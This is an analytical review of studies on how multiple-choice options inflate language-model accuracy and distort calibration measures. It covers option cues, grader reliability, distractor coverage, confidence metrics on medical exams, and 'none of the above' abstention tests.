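Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared the accuracy of 25 open models with and without answer options, correcting for guessing. They used 15 benchmarks, including MMLU, MedMCQA, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and several sets of mathematics problems. Where a benchmark had no options, they mostly used existing multiple-choice versions, whose wrong options came from other models' wrong answers. They removed questions that seemed to depend on their options and graded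 the free answers by rule, without a judge model.

All models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the difference was larger for reasoning models. Raman and colleagues adjusted each model's free-text score by adding the points it would have gained by guessing at random on the questions it missed. Even after this adjustment, reasoning models tended to do better with options.

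### What the options give away

An option list can help a model in several ways besides lucky guessing. The simplest is that the model works out an answer, finds it isn't listed, and picks the closest option. A model that calculates 41.7 can choose 42 over 58, 73 and 90 even if it made an error. Raman and colleagues found this in about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right only with options, so most of the advantage must have other causes.

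Answer options can also show that a model has made a mistake. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models write longer replies when they are given options. A model typically solves the problem first without using the options. If its result matches none of them, it tries again or checks them one by one. This helps only when the model's wrong answer is not listed. If a model's first answer for the capital of Australia is Sydney, a list of Canberra, Perth, Darwin and Hobart shows that the answer is wrong, but a list that includes Sydney does not. The second attempts may also explain part of the difference in token use between the two formats in the medical test. If so, the longer replies are part of how the options help, not an unrelated flaw in the comparison.

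Whether a model sees the options before or after it reasons also seems to matter. Raman and colleagues had some models reason about the question first, then showed them the options and let them give only a letter. Multiple-choice scores from this procedure predicted free-text performance well. But they used it only on models without built-in reasoning, because reasoning models produce a new chain of thought before every reply. Differences between this procedure and showing the options from the start may therefore partly reflect differences between the two kinds of model.

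**Cues in the wording** of the options can help a model choose the correct one without reading the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this with the question hidden. It got 39% on MMLU, where random choice would give 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where random choice would give 10%. It got 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with two options each. The correct options in these sets must differ from the wrong ones in some systematic way unrelated to the question, such as more cautious wording.

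These figures show how much information the options contain, but they do not show that a model uses it in an ordinary test. Qwen3-4B had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, and without that training it got 23% on MMLU-Pro. A model that also sees the question may not need such cues. But 41% is only what one small model scored, so there may be other cues it missed.

A list can also reveal the subject of the question. Someone who reads only "naloxone, acetylcysteine, flumazenil, atropine" can tell that the question concerns an antidote. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed their models only the four options and asked them to write the question. The best model's question matched the original in 27% of cases. Another language model, run twice, judged that 107 of a sample of 120 successful attempts could be inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. In an ordinary test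 the model already has the question, but it can still infer from the options how specific its answer should be, for example whether to name a drug or a class of drugs.

Answer options probably help a model most by letting it recognise the correct answer. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *The Benchmark Illusion* by varying the options in the list. They tested Qwen3-8B on TyDiQA, a set of questions in several languages, each with a passage to read. The model always had to write its answer, and a program checked whether the reply contained the expected text.

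| List in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9 |
| Three distractors, without the correct answer | 42.2 |
| Four unrelated answers | 32.1 |
| Three distractors and the correct answer | 75.8 |

Accuracy is lower in the second row than in the first, so the list did not help mainly by showing the expected form of an answer. Accuracy rose only when the list included the correct answer for the model to copy. The distractors were correct answers to other questions, so many may have been easy to reject, and the grading program favours a model that can copy the exact words. Even so, these results rule out the idea that any list of plausible answers would help.

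Wen and colleagues studied pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it needs fewer resources to run. They removed half of a model's weights and retested it on questions it had answered correctly both with and without answer options. On 28.1% of these questions, the pruned model could still select the correct option but no longer produced the answer when the options were withheld. The share was 12% for English, 39% for Swahili and 50% for Bengali. In two other models, it was 38.7% for Mistral-7B and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini.

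Among the questions that the pruned model got right only with options, the first token of the correct answer still ranked high, with a median rank of 3.5 out of about 152,000 tokens. A model that always writes the most probable token will not write one ranked third or fourth, but it can still score the correct answer above the three other options. Ten random samples included the correct answer for 57.0% of questions before pruning and 56.3% after. On the same questions, the accuracy of the single most probable reply fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. Pruning therefore changed which answer came first much more than it changed which answers the model could give. In the smaller Qwen3 models, however, pruning reduced multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as accuracy without options.

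### When options make a model worse

Accuracy does not always fall when the options are withheld. Raman and colleagues report that smaller models were easily misled by difficult distractors and tended to do worse with options than in free text. Removing unlisted answers never lowers the correct answer's rank, so the list must have changed the models' probabilities, perhaps by making a distractor more probable than it was with the question alone.

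The lower accuracy with distractors alone in the pruning study fits this explanation. So does a result from Fang and colleagues, who named possible diagnoses to a model after it had given its own. With no advice, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was about 73%. It fell to 59.4% when the model was told that several clinicians supported a wrong diagnosis, and rose to 82.9% when it was given both the wrong and the correct diagnosis without being told how many clinicians supported each. Appeals to authority probably contributed to these changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of a distractor in an exam.

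A model can also have similar average accuracy in two formats but get different questions right in each. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. In one format, the model saw one option at a time and had to say whether it was correct, earning a point only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the others. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% it achieved with free-form answers, but the questions it got right often differed between the two formats.

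Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π to measure how well each test format agreed with a mathematical check of the model's free answers. Scott's π is 1 when two methods agree on every answer and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It was 0.43 for the one-option format, 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice and 0.07 for the cloze form. In 85% of the disagreements between multiple choice and the check, the model earned a point with options but was wrong without them. Similar average scores are therefore weak evidence that one format can replace another.

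### How reliable are the graders?

Free-form answers have to be graded, and a grader that rejects correct ones makes the fall in accuracy look larger than it is. Chandak and colleagues recommend a method called answer matching. One model answers the question without seeing the options. A second model receives the question, this answer and a reference answer, and checks whether the two answers are equivalent. The second model can do this without solving the question. In the paracetamol example, it only has to identify "NAC" as another name for acetylcysteine.

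Checking an answer against a reference is much easier than judging it without one. On the MATH problems, a matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the mathematical check (π = 0.97). The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it.

Most subjects have no such check, so Chandak and colleagues graded about 800 answers by hand for each of two other benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond (the hardest 198 questions of GPQA). Two graders worked independently and often used web searches and calculators. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer, which left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA Diamond. On these, the larger matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Judge models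 without the reference did worse, and for DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini, more than 80% of the errors came from accepting wrong answers.

Even on the 126 GPQA questions that people had checked, accuracy dropped by over 20% when the options were withheld, and the best model scored about 60%. So questions that make no sense without their options do not explain the whole gap, though they could explain much of it in an unfiltered set.

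Answer matching has limits. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with several distinct correct answers because grading against a single reference answer would have marked some correct answers wrong. They did not test responses designed to fool the grader, such as vague ones or ones that give several answers at once. Their human graders also relied on the reference answers, so a mistake in those would affect both the human and the model graders.

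Nananukul and Kejriwal used the same basic method and had a veterinarian check 50 of the judge's decisions. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the 25 acceptances, and considered the other acceptance borderline. If a random sample of 25 rejections contains no mistakes, the true error rate is unlikely to be above about 11%. Correcting errors at that rate would raise the models' accuracy without answer options by five or six points, much less than the 31 points they had lost. The check is less informative about questions with several valid answers, because the judge compared each reply with one official answer.

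In the diagnostic study, by contrast, GPT-5-mini erred mostly by accepting diagnoses it should have rejected. Fang and colleagues had two resident physicians review 70 of its decisions. The physicians confirmed only 46 of 67 ratings in which it had accepted a diagnosis, and found one valid match among 68 in which it had not. Many of the doubtful acceptances involved conditions related to the correct diagnosis or more specific forms of it.

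Without options, the text-matching program alone gives an average accuracy of 35.0%, and GPT-5-mini raises it to 57.0% by accepting more answers. If only 46 of every 67 of those additional acceptances are valid, accuracy is about 50%, and the fall is about 27 points instead of 20. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, but it suggests that the two medical studies' results are closer than their published averages.

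Stricter rules can produce the opposite error, marking an acceptable answer wrong. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a pruned model was asked when the Azores were discovered. The expected answer was "Around 1427", and the model wrote "the 15th century". The program marked this wrong because the expected text was missing, although 1427 is in the 15th century. The model's answer is less precise than the expected one, but a person asking the question might still accept it.

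### How many wrong answers were not on the list?

None of these studies reports how many of the wrong free answers lay outside the options. Fang and colleagues' procedure assigned each diagnosis to an option or to none, but they do not give the share assigned to none. That share would show how often the models gave a diagnosis that the question's author had not listed.

Twelve models tested by Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 30,912 free answers, of which about 15,200 were wrong. Only 482, or about 3% of the wrong answers, repeated a listed distractor word for word. The share that matched a distractor in meaning could be higher, because a model can give a listed answer in different words.

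Of about 15,700 correct free answers, only 3,892 (25%) repeated the correct option word for word. If the models were equally likely to use a distractor's exact wording when they gave it as their answer, about 1,950 of their wrong answers were among the listed options. That is 13% of all wrong answers, so about 87% would be outside the options.

The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If distractors are longer or more oddly worded than correct answers, models would reproduce their exact wording less often, and the true share of wrong answers on the list would be higher than estimated. Some answers that the judge rejected may also have been vague versions of the correct one, or true statements that differed from the key, so a better list could not have included them as wrong answers. The figure also counts only the single reply that each model gave and ignores the probabilities of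 other replies it could have given.

If distractor coverage were near 0.13, an open probability of 0.5 would become a closed-list confidence of almost 0.9. Coverage would be easy to count directly with the data from either medical study. An evaluator would only need to have the judge check whether each rejected answer matches one of the three distractors, then have a doctor review a sample of the rest to separate real errors from correct answers missing from the key.

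## Whether confidence measured on listed options carries over to free answers

A model that becomes less accurate without answer options can still be well calibrated, as long as its confidence falls with its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 exam questions, 50 with higher confidence and 50 with lower. The table shows two ways it could behave when the options are withheld.

| | More confident half | Less confident half | Accuracy | ECE |
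|---|---|---|---|---|
| With options | 0.9, 45 of 50 right | 0.7, 35 of 50 right | 80% | 0 |
| Without, confidence falls | 0.7, 35 of 50 right | 0.3, 15 of 50 right | 50% | 0 |
| Without, confidence stays | 0.9, 35 of 50 right | 0.7, 15 of 50 right | 50% | 0.30 |

The last two rows have the same accuracy and the same AUROC (0.70), so neither measure distinguishes them. The difference would matter to a clinic that acts on every answer with a confidence of 0.9 and sends the rest to a doctor. When the options are listed, the clinic acts on 5 wrong answers. Without the options, it acts on none if the model's confidence falls and on 15 if it stays the same.

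Good calibration on a list is therefore weak evidence of good calibration without one. The small model that had a closed-list confidence of 0.80 in Canberra and an open probability of 0.12 could even be perfectly calibrated in both formats, if it got 80% of such questions right with a list and 12% right without one.

### Early evidence from lettered options

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that language models were well calibrated on listed options. They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, now several generations old, on MMLU, the multiple-choice tasks in the BIG-Bench collection, and three other sets. The prompt labeled each option with a letter, and the researchers used the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence in that option. For the largest models, these probabilities closely matched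 accuracy, even on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial that the prompt lists the options. They would not expect calibrated probabilities otherwise, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would compete for probability as separate answers. They also pointed out that a model can do well on the lettered test just by comparing a few concrete options.

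One of the two measures used for free answers was P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. The largest model was well calibrated when the proposed answers were options listed in exam questions, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. When it judged its own answers to trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, P(True) was poorly calibrated without solved examples and usually lay near 0.5. Twenty examples made it reasonably well calibrated. Part of the difficulty may be that a model's own mistakes look plausible to it. Models of every size judged answers more accurately when smaller models had written them.

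The other measure was P(IK), for "I know". Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 free answers to each question and trained the model to predict, from the question alone, what share would be right. That share is an estimate of the correct answer's open probability. After training on trivia questions from TriviaQA, the largest models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks they were often poorly calibrated, and mostly too low. A model can thus learn calibrated confidence in its free answers, but in this experiment it learned from graded free answers. None of these tests compared the same questions with and without options.

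*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both formats, but its design does not allow a direct comparison either, because the models, questions and confidence measure all differed between them. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered MMLU questions, and their confidence was the letter probabilities, normalised over the four options. A GPT-4o model answered TriviaQA questions, and its confidence was P(True). Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions so that confidence was spread about evenly over its range, so the accuracies (55%, 50% and 63%) partly reflect that selection.

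The study mainly examined how people judge a model's answers. The 301 participants saw the model's explanation but not its confidence, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. They tended to overestimate accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. Wording the explanations to match the model's confidence reduced the error. This remedy requires a confidence figure that is accurate for the format people use, which in a chat is usually free text.

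### Does adding distractors improve calibration?

*Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) compared free answers with listed options on the same questions. It tested nine models, including three versions of GPT-4 and four Llama models, on three sets of factual questions: SimpleQA (4,326 deliberately hard questions), FaVIQ (2,922 based on what people really ask) and 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. In the first run, each model wrote an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In the second, the prompt also listed the correct answer and three distractors in random order, and stated that one of the options was correct.

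GPT-4o-mini wrote the distractors, under instructions to make them wrong but plausible, about as specific as the correct answer, and of the same type, such as dates for a question about a date. The same model graded the answers, and its grades agreed well with human grades (κ = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

With the options, accuracy rose for every model on every set, and ECE fell in 25 of the 27 combinations. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 8.5% to 47.4%. These are the averages over the nine models:

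| Question set | Accuracy without options (%) | Accuracy with options (%) | ECE without | ECE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 11.9 | 53.1 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| FaVIQ | 42.6 | 68.7 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 78.9 | 87.4 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Chhikara concludes that distractors can substantially reduce miscalibration. The idea comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident if they have to consider alternatives before deciding. But the list also contained the correct answer, so choosing from it was much easier than answering freely. If confidence stayed the same, the higher accuracy alone would lower ECE.

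The published figures suggest that this is mostly what happened. On SimpleQA, average ECE was 0.43 lower with options and accuracy was 0.41 higher. If a model is overconfident in every group of answers, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding ECE and accuracy gives the average confidence. Estimated this way, average confidence fell only slightly when options were added, from about 0.82 to 0.80 on SimpleQA and from 0.90 to 0.87 on FaVIQ. (If the ECE calculation leaves out questions that a model did not attempt, the SimpleQA estimate without options is about 0.83.)

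The results for each type of question fit the same explanation. Chhikara reports the largest relative drop in ECE for SimpleQA questions about people, and suggests that listing options corrects overconfidence when names are easily confused. Average ECE on these questions fell by 0.49, and average accuracy rose by 49 points. On questions about places, where the drop was smallest, ECE fell by 0.31 and accuracy rose by 31 points.

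Random guessing alone would have produced part of the improvement. If GPT-4o-mini had answered 8.5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly from knowledge and guessed at random on the rest, it would have got 31% right. With unchanged confidence, its ECE would have fallen from 0.75 to about 0.52, even though its confidence would be no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The two exceptions were GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo on TriviaQA, the easiest set. GPT-4o's ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.083 with the options. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but that cannot be the whole explanation. Confidence cannot exceed 1 and the model got only 4.5% of the questions wrong, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.045 to its ECE. The other 0.038 or more must come from underconfidence. We would expect this if the model's stated confidence stays about the same as questions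 get easier, because its ECE would fall until accuracy passed confidence and then rise.

Difficulty has a similar effect when there are no distractors. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) used LifeEval, a test whose difficulty depends on how wide a margin of years it allows. With the easiest margin, 20 years, models stated an average confidence of 80.5% and were right 92.0% of the time. As the margin narrowed, overconfidence grew because the models did not lower their confidence enough.

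Models are not always better calibrated on easier questions, though. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks. They measured confidence using the probabilities of the answer letters, which may follow difficulty more closely than the confidence that chat models state.

### What a fair control would look like

An experiment testing whether considering alternatives makes a model's confidence better calibrated has to keep accuracy fixed. The model could first answer freely, then see three distractors, and then state its confidence in the answer it has already given. For a second group of questions, it would see three unrelated answers instead, and for a third group, no list. Neither kind of list would include the correct answer. The list couldn't change accuracy, so any change in ECE after the model sees it would have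 to come from the stated confidence.

The experiment should also report AUROC, because an overconfident model can lower its ECE just by reducing its confidence equally on every answer. If the distractors help a model reconsider, its confidence should drop more on wrong answers than on right ones.

Kadavath and colleagues came close to this design. Before asking for P(True), they showed the model five of its own free answers to the question, including the one it had to judge. This clearly improved its judgements on tasks with short answers, although the five might not have included a correct one. But if "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice and "James Monroe" once, the model can also see which answer it gives more often, so the gain may come partly from agreement among the samples rather than from seeing alternatives.

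*CaliDist* (2026) uses distractors only to adjust confidence. It adds distracting text to the prompt, measures how much a model's prediction and uncertainty change, and scales the original confidence accordingly. Across six models and seven classification tasks, average ECE fell from 23% to 7%. Because this gain does not depend on revealing the correct answer, it is better evidence that a model's reaction to distractors contains information about its reliability. But classification labels are fixed in advance, so the result does not extend directly to free answers.

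The number of options also affects confidence. *Self-Ensemble* (2025) reports that when there are many options, models have too little confidence in their correct choices and too much in their wrong ones. To correct this, it splits the options into smaller groups and combines the results. Confidence measured on four options may therefore not carry over even to a longer list.

### Medical questions in both formats

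In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) mainly studied whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion changes a model's answers. They also tested three models on unaltered medical questions from MedQA, in both multiple-choice and free-answer formats. For the free-answer format, they used GPT-5-mini to rewrite only the final question of each item, for example from "Which of the following is the most likely pathology" to "What is the most likely pathology".

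Testoni and Calixto measured confidence by the agreement among ten samples. In the multiple-choice format, they put the options in a new order for each sample. In the free format, they used GPT-5-mini to group the answers by clinical meaning. They then calculated the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all ten answers agree and grows as the answers spread out. The confidence score is 1 minus the entropy divided by its maximum.

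| Model | Accuracy, options → free (%) | Confidence, options → free (%) | Brier score, options → free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 → 37.1 | 60.0 → 70.8 | 0.20 → 0.32 |
| Qwen3-30B | 73.4 → 50.5 | 83.2 → 87.9 | 0.17 → 0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2 → 69.3 | 92.7 → 90.2 | 0.07 → 0.24 |

Accuracy fell by 20 to 23 points, while average confidence rose for two of the models and fell by less than 3 points for GPT-5.1. These results are close to the third row of the example at the start of this section.

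Attaching a confidence of 0.5 to every answer always gives a Brier score of 0.25. In the free format, Llama and Qwen did worse than that. GPT-5.1 scored 0.24, but it would have scored about 0.21 by attaching its average accuracy, 0.69, to every answer. With the options, all three models did better than they would have by attaching their average accuracy to every answer. A hospital that had tested them only on multiple-choice questions would have concluded that their confidence was informative.

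Some of the difference could come from the confidence scale. Four options allow at most four groups of answers, while ten free answers can form ten, so the maximum entropy is larger for free answers. If six samples give one answer and four give another, confidence is 0.51 when the maximum is set for four groups and 0.71 when it is set for ten. If the free format used the maximum for ten groups, converting its averages to the four-group scale gives about 0.52 for Llama, 0.80 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT-5.1. Confidence would then have fallen in all three models, but only by 3 to 9 points, and would still exceed accuracy by 14 to 29 points.

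Grading errors may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. GPT-5-mini judged the free answers against the official ones, and a clinician agreed with 89% of its judgements. Even if GPT-5-mini had rejected a correct answer in every case where they disagreed, fixing those errors would raise accuracy by only about 11 points, roughly half of the drop.

Confidence from repeated samples is also misleading when a model keeps giving the same wrong diagnosis. In a multiple-choice test, this can happen only if that diagnosis is listed. Otherwise the model has to choose something else, and its choices may vary when the options are reordered, which lowers its confidence. The list could therefore make confidence from samples look more reliable than it is. Testoni and Calixto did not test this explanation.

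### Poor calibration on the list itself

Newer models are not necessarily well calibrated on listed options. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 1,552 four-option questions from the MIR, the exam that allocates specialist training posts to doctors in Spain. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 3 27B and MedGemma 27B, a medically trained version of Gemma. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option's number, normalised over the four options.

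Average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.99, but accuracy was 62% to 76%, and ECE ranged from 0.21 to 0.29. Confidence was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 for the smallest model and 0.80 for the others. Medical training made MedGemma slightly less confident than Gemma and lowered its ECE by 0.026, but it lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points and barely changed its AUROC.

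Kadavath and colleagues saw similar overconfidence after chat training, and largely removed it with one adjustment that spread the probabilities more evenly over the options. An adjustment like this matches confidence to accuracy in the question format used to fit it. Gemma chooses the right listed option 76% of the time, so the adjustment could lower its average confidence to 0.76. That would still be too high for free answers if accuracy on them were 20 points lower.

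Another limit of confidence over a list is that a model relying on it would never have a reason to leave an exam question blank. A right answer earns three points, a wrong one loses one, and a blank earns nothing, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%. The probabilities of the four options add up to 100%, so the largest is never below 25%.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues replaced each confidence value with the accuracy of similarly confident answers on the other exams. Leaving questions blank still never improved the score, because even the least confident tenth of each model's answers was right 30% to 45% of the time. Accuracy on free answers has no such floor, because a model's most common answer can have an open probability of 0.1 and be right even less often.

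Unsound reasons for rejecting distractors also went undetected. For 108 questions with commentary from physicians, Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked the models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option, then used Llama 3.3 70B to compare these reasons with the commentary. Gemma rejected at least one distractor for a bad reason in 13% of the questions it answered correctly, compared with 15% for MedGemma, 19% for Qwen3-14B and 38% for Qwen3-8B.

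One question asked for the most plausible cause of newly clubbed fingers in a former smoker with chronic lung disease. MedGemma correctly chose lung cancer, but rejected pulmonary fibrosis because it "is not usually associated with digital clubbing". Fibrosis is a classic cause of clubbing, and the physician had rejected it only because it does not cause clubbing so suddenly. The mistake did not lower the model's score on this question, but it could harm a patient if a doctor asked the model what else might explain the clubbing.

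The models were no less confident in correct answers with an unsound rejection than in those without one. The difference in average confidence ranged from −0.004 to +0.020, but average confidence was so close to 1 that little difference could show. No physician checked Llama's grading, and it contained at least one clear type of error. Llama marked sound reasons as wrong when the model was rejecting a negatively worded option, which inflates the shares of unsound rejections. The written reasons may also differ from whatever produced the choice, since the confidence values came from a separate run in which the models gave only a number. Asking for reasons lowered Gemma's accuracy on these questions from 77% to 62%.

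## Offering "none of the above" or "I don't know" as an option

Adding "none of the above" as a fifth option seems to solve the problem of an incomplete list. In the Australian question, the model gave 0.85 of its probability to unlisted answers, mostly Sydney. The new option should receive that 0.85, and confidence in Canberra should fall from 0.80 to its open probability, 0.12.

The argument has three premises. The model must give the catch-all the combined probability of every answer not on the list. It must be able to reject each listed answer, including ones it would not have generated itself. And the wording of the catch-all must not matter, so "none of the above" and "I don't know" must get the same probability. If the model instead treats the catch-all as one more option and gives it 0.15, the other four share the remaining 0.85 in their old proportions, and confidence in Canberra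 is still 0.68.

The calculation doesn't guarantee the first premise. A model computes the probability of the letter E just as it does for A or B, without adding up the probabilities of the answers that E stands for. A direct test would compare the probability of E with the share of free answers that fall outside the list. Researchers have mostly used an indirect test, replacing the correct answer with a catch-all and counting how often the model chooses it. If the premises hold, the catch-all should receive the probability of the answer it replaced.

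### Removing the correct answer

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models this way: 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Chat. The questions came from MedMCQA, MedQA and the medical journal JAMA's Clinical Challenges, each of which presents a complicated real case followed by the question "What would you do next?" Each open model answered 1,200 questions from each set, and each OpenAI model answered 400.

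The researchers first measured accuracy on questions that offered the correct answer and one to four randomly chosen wrong answers. Then they replaced the correct answer with "None of the Above" and told the models to select it after ruling out every other option. The table gives the results when models had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

| Question set | Distractors | Average accuracy (%) | Average choice of "none" (%) | GPT-5.2 accuracy (%) | GPT-5.2 choice of "none" (%) |
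|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 1 | 74.6 | 57.0 | 92.2 | 80.8 |
| | 2 | 65.4 | 41.6 | 86.5 | 66.0 |
| | 3 | 59.3 | 32.1 | 84.0 | 51.5 |
| MedQA | 1 | 76.6 | 64.8 | 95.5 | 92.0 |
| | 2 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 93.2 | 79.8 |
| | 3 | 62.0 | 38.4 | 92.2 | 74.0 |
| | 4 | 57.4 | 30.0 | 90.5 | 65.0 |
| JAMA | 1 | 71.1 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| | 2 | 59.3 | 36.8 | 83.8 | 63.0 |
| | 3 | 52.5 | 26.0 | 78.5 | 50.7 |

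A model choosing at random among three distractors and "none" would pick "none" 25% of the time, and on the JAMA cases the average was 26.0%. Some models chose it far less often, including Gemma 3 1B at only 7.3%, which suggests a bias against the option and not just a lack of knowledge.

GPT-5.2 did much better than average but still chose a wrong answer in about half of the JAMA cases. In their discussion, Guo and colleagues describe its abstention rate as the lowest of all the models, but in their results with three distractors, it had the highest rate on the JAMA cases and the second-highest on MedQA.

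They call the gap between a model's accuracy and how often it chooses "none" the humility deficit, and report that it widens as models get larger. This is partly because a very weak model has little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B got 24.4% of the JAMA cases right and chose "none" in 24.0%, so its deficit is almost zero only because both figures are close to what guessing would give. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model chose "none" in 7.3% of cases and the largest in 19.5%, while accuracy rose from 30.5% to 58.7%. The largest model was better at both tasks, even though its deficit was larger.

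As the number of distractors grew, the rate at which models chose "none" also fell faster than their accuracy. Guo and colleagues conclude that models increasingly avoid abstaining as the list gets longer, but the second premise offers a simpler explanation. A model can recognise Canberra as the right answer without being able to rule out Perth, but to choose "none" it has to rule out every listed answer. If it rejects each distractor independently with a probability of 0.9, it rejects all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). On MedMCQA, GPT-5.2 chose "none" over a single distractor in 80.8% of cases. Squaring and cubing this figure predicts 65.3% for two distractors and 52.8% for three, and the observed rates were 66.0% and 51.5%. On the other two sets, the observed rates were 4 to 8 points below predictions made the same way, so the model may also have been reluctant to abstain there.

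CLEAR never offers "none of the above" together with the correct answer, so a model that tends to choose "none" regardless of the question would score well. Llama 3.1 8B chose "none" on 78.2% of the MedQA questions with three distractors, although it got only 62.1% right when the correct answer was listed. Llama 3.1 70B chose "none" on only 41.3% but got 79.1% right. Without knowing how often each model would choose "none" when the correct answer is also listed, we cannot tell whether the 8B model is better at detecting a missing answer.

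*Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* tested models on bladder images with "none of the above" as an option. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o almost never chose it wrongly (specificity was above 97%), but they chose it for only 9.5% to 27.3% of the images where it was right. OpenAI's o3 chose it for 45.5% of those images when it had no solved examples. These models gave the option too little probability.

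### When "none of the above" is not true

Deleting the correct answer does not always make "none of the above" correct. Many medical questions ask for the best treatment or the most likely diagnosis, and when the best option is gone, the second best may still be a reasonable choice.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and had a clinician check whether this was now the correct choice. The clinician confirmed that it was in only 68 of them. If that proportion held in CLEAR, a perfect model would choose "none" on about two-thirds of the full MedQA questions. Guo and colleagues do not describe a similar check. The problem is probably worse for the JAMA cases, because "What would you do next?" often has more than one defensible answer. It also gets worse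 with each added distractor, which is another reason models would choose "none" less often as the list grows.

On the 68 questions that passed the check, all six models still lost accuracy, even though they reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four, which were not reasoning models, fell by 26 to 38 points, with Llama 3.3 70B dropping from 80.9% to 42.6%. Invalid questions therefore cannot explain the whole effect. The sample is small, though, and DeepSeek-R1's loss is six questions.

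*WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) dealt with the same problem on a larger scale. The researchers replaced one randomly chosen option with "None of the above" in questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They left unchanged any question that a trained classifier identified as asking for the best of several acceptable answers, about 20% of MMLU. The average accuracy of the 18 open models they tested fell 12.2 points, from 70.8% to 58.5%.

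That is a large loss for this design, because replacing a random option in a four-option question removes the correct answer only a quarter of the time. If every question had four options and the whole loss came from questions where "none" had become correct, accuracy on those questions would have fallen by about 49 points. Unlike CLEAR, this test also penalises a model that chooses "none" too readily, because most questions still list the correct answer.

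Newer models have done much better on MedQA. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested four of them on the same 100 questions with and without the correct answer among the options. In the prompt for the altered questions, Afrasyab told the models that one option might indicate that the answer was not listed.

| Model | Accuracy, answer listed (%) | Chose "none", answer removed (%) |
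|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 94 |

Results on 300 questions were similar. But on 200 MedMCQA questions with the correct answer removed, the models chose a wrong answer 25% to 41% of the time.

These models were newer than those in CLEAR, they could reason before answering, and the prompt hinted at the right choice, so we can't tell from this study which of these made the difference. Some of the "none" answers scored as correct on MedQA may also have been wrong. Afrasyab does not describe a clinician's check of the altered questions, and the models chose "none" on 82% to 94% of them. In Bedi and colleagues' study, a clinician accepted "none" for 68% of questions. The samples differ, but the hint may have led models to reject an answer that a doctor would have defended.

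### Three wordings of the same option

Guo and colleagues also replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On average, models chose "none of the above" most often, "I don't know" less often and "I need assistance" least. With three distractors from the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" about 50% of the time, "I don't know" about 25% and "I need assistance" about 20%. Even with a single distractor, models chose "I need assistance" in only 36% of cases on average, 14 percentage points below chance.

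The third premise therefore fails, at least for these models. If an evaluator used the catch-all option to estimate the probability of unlisted answers, the estimate for GPT-5.2 would vary by a factor of two or more depending on the wording.

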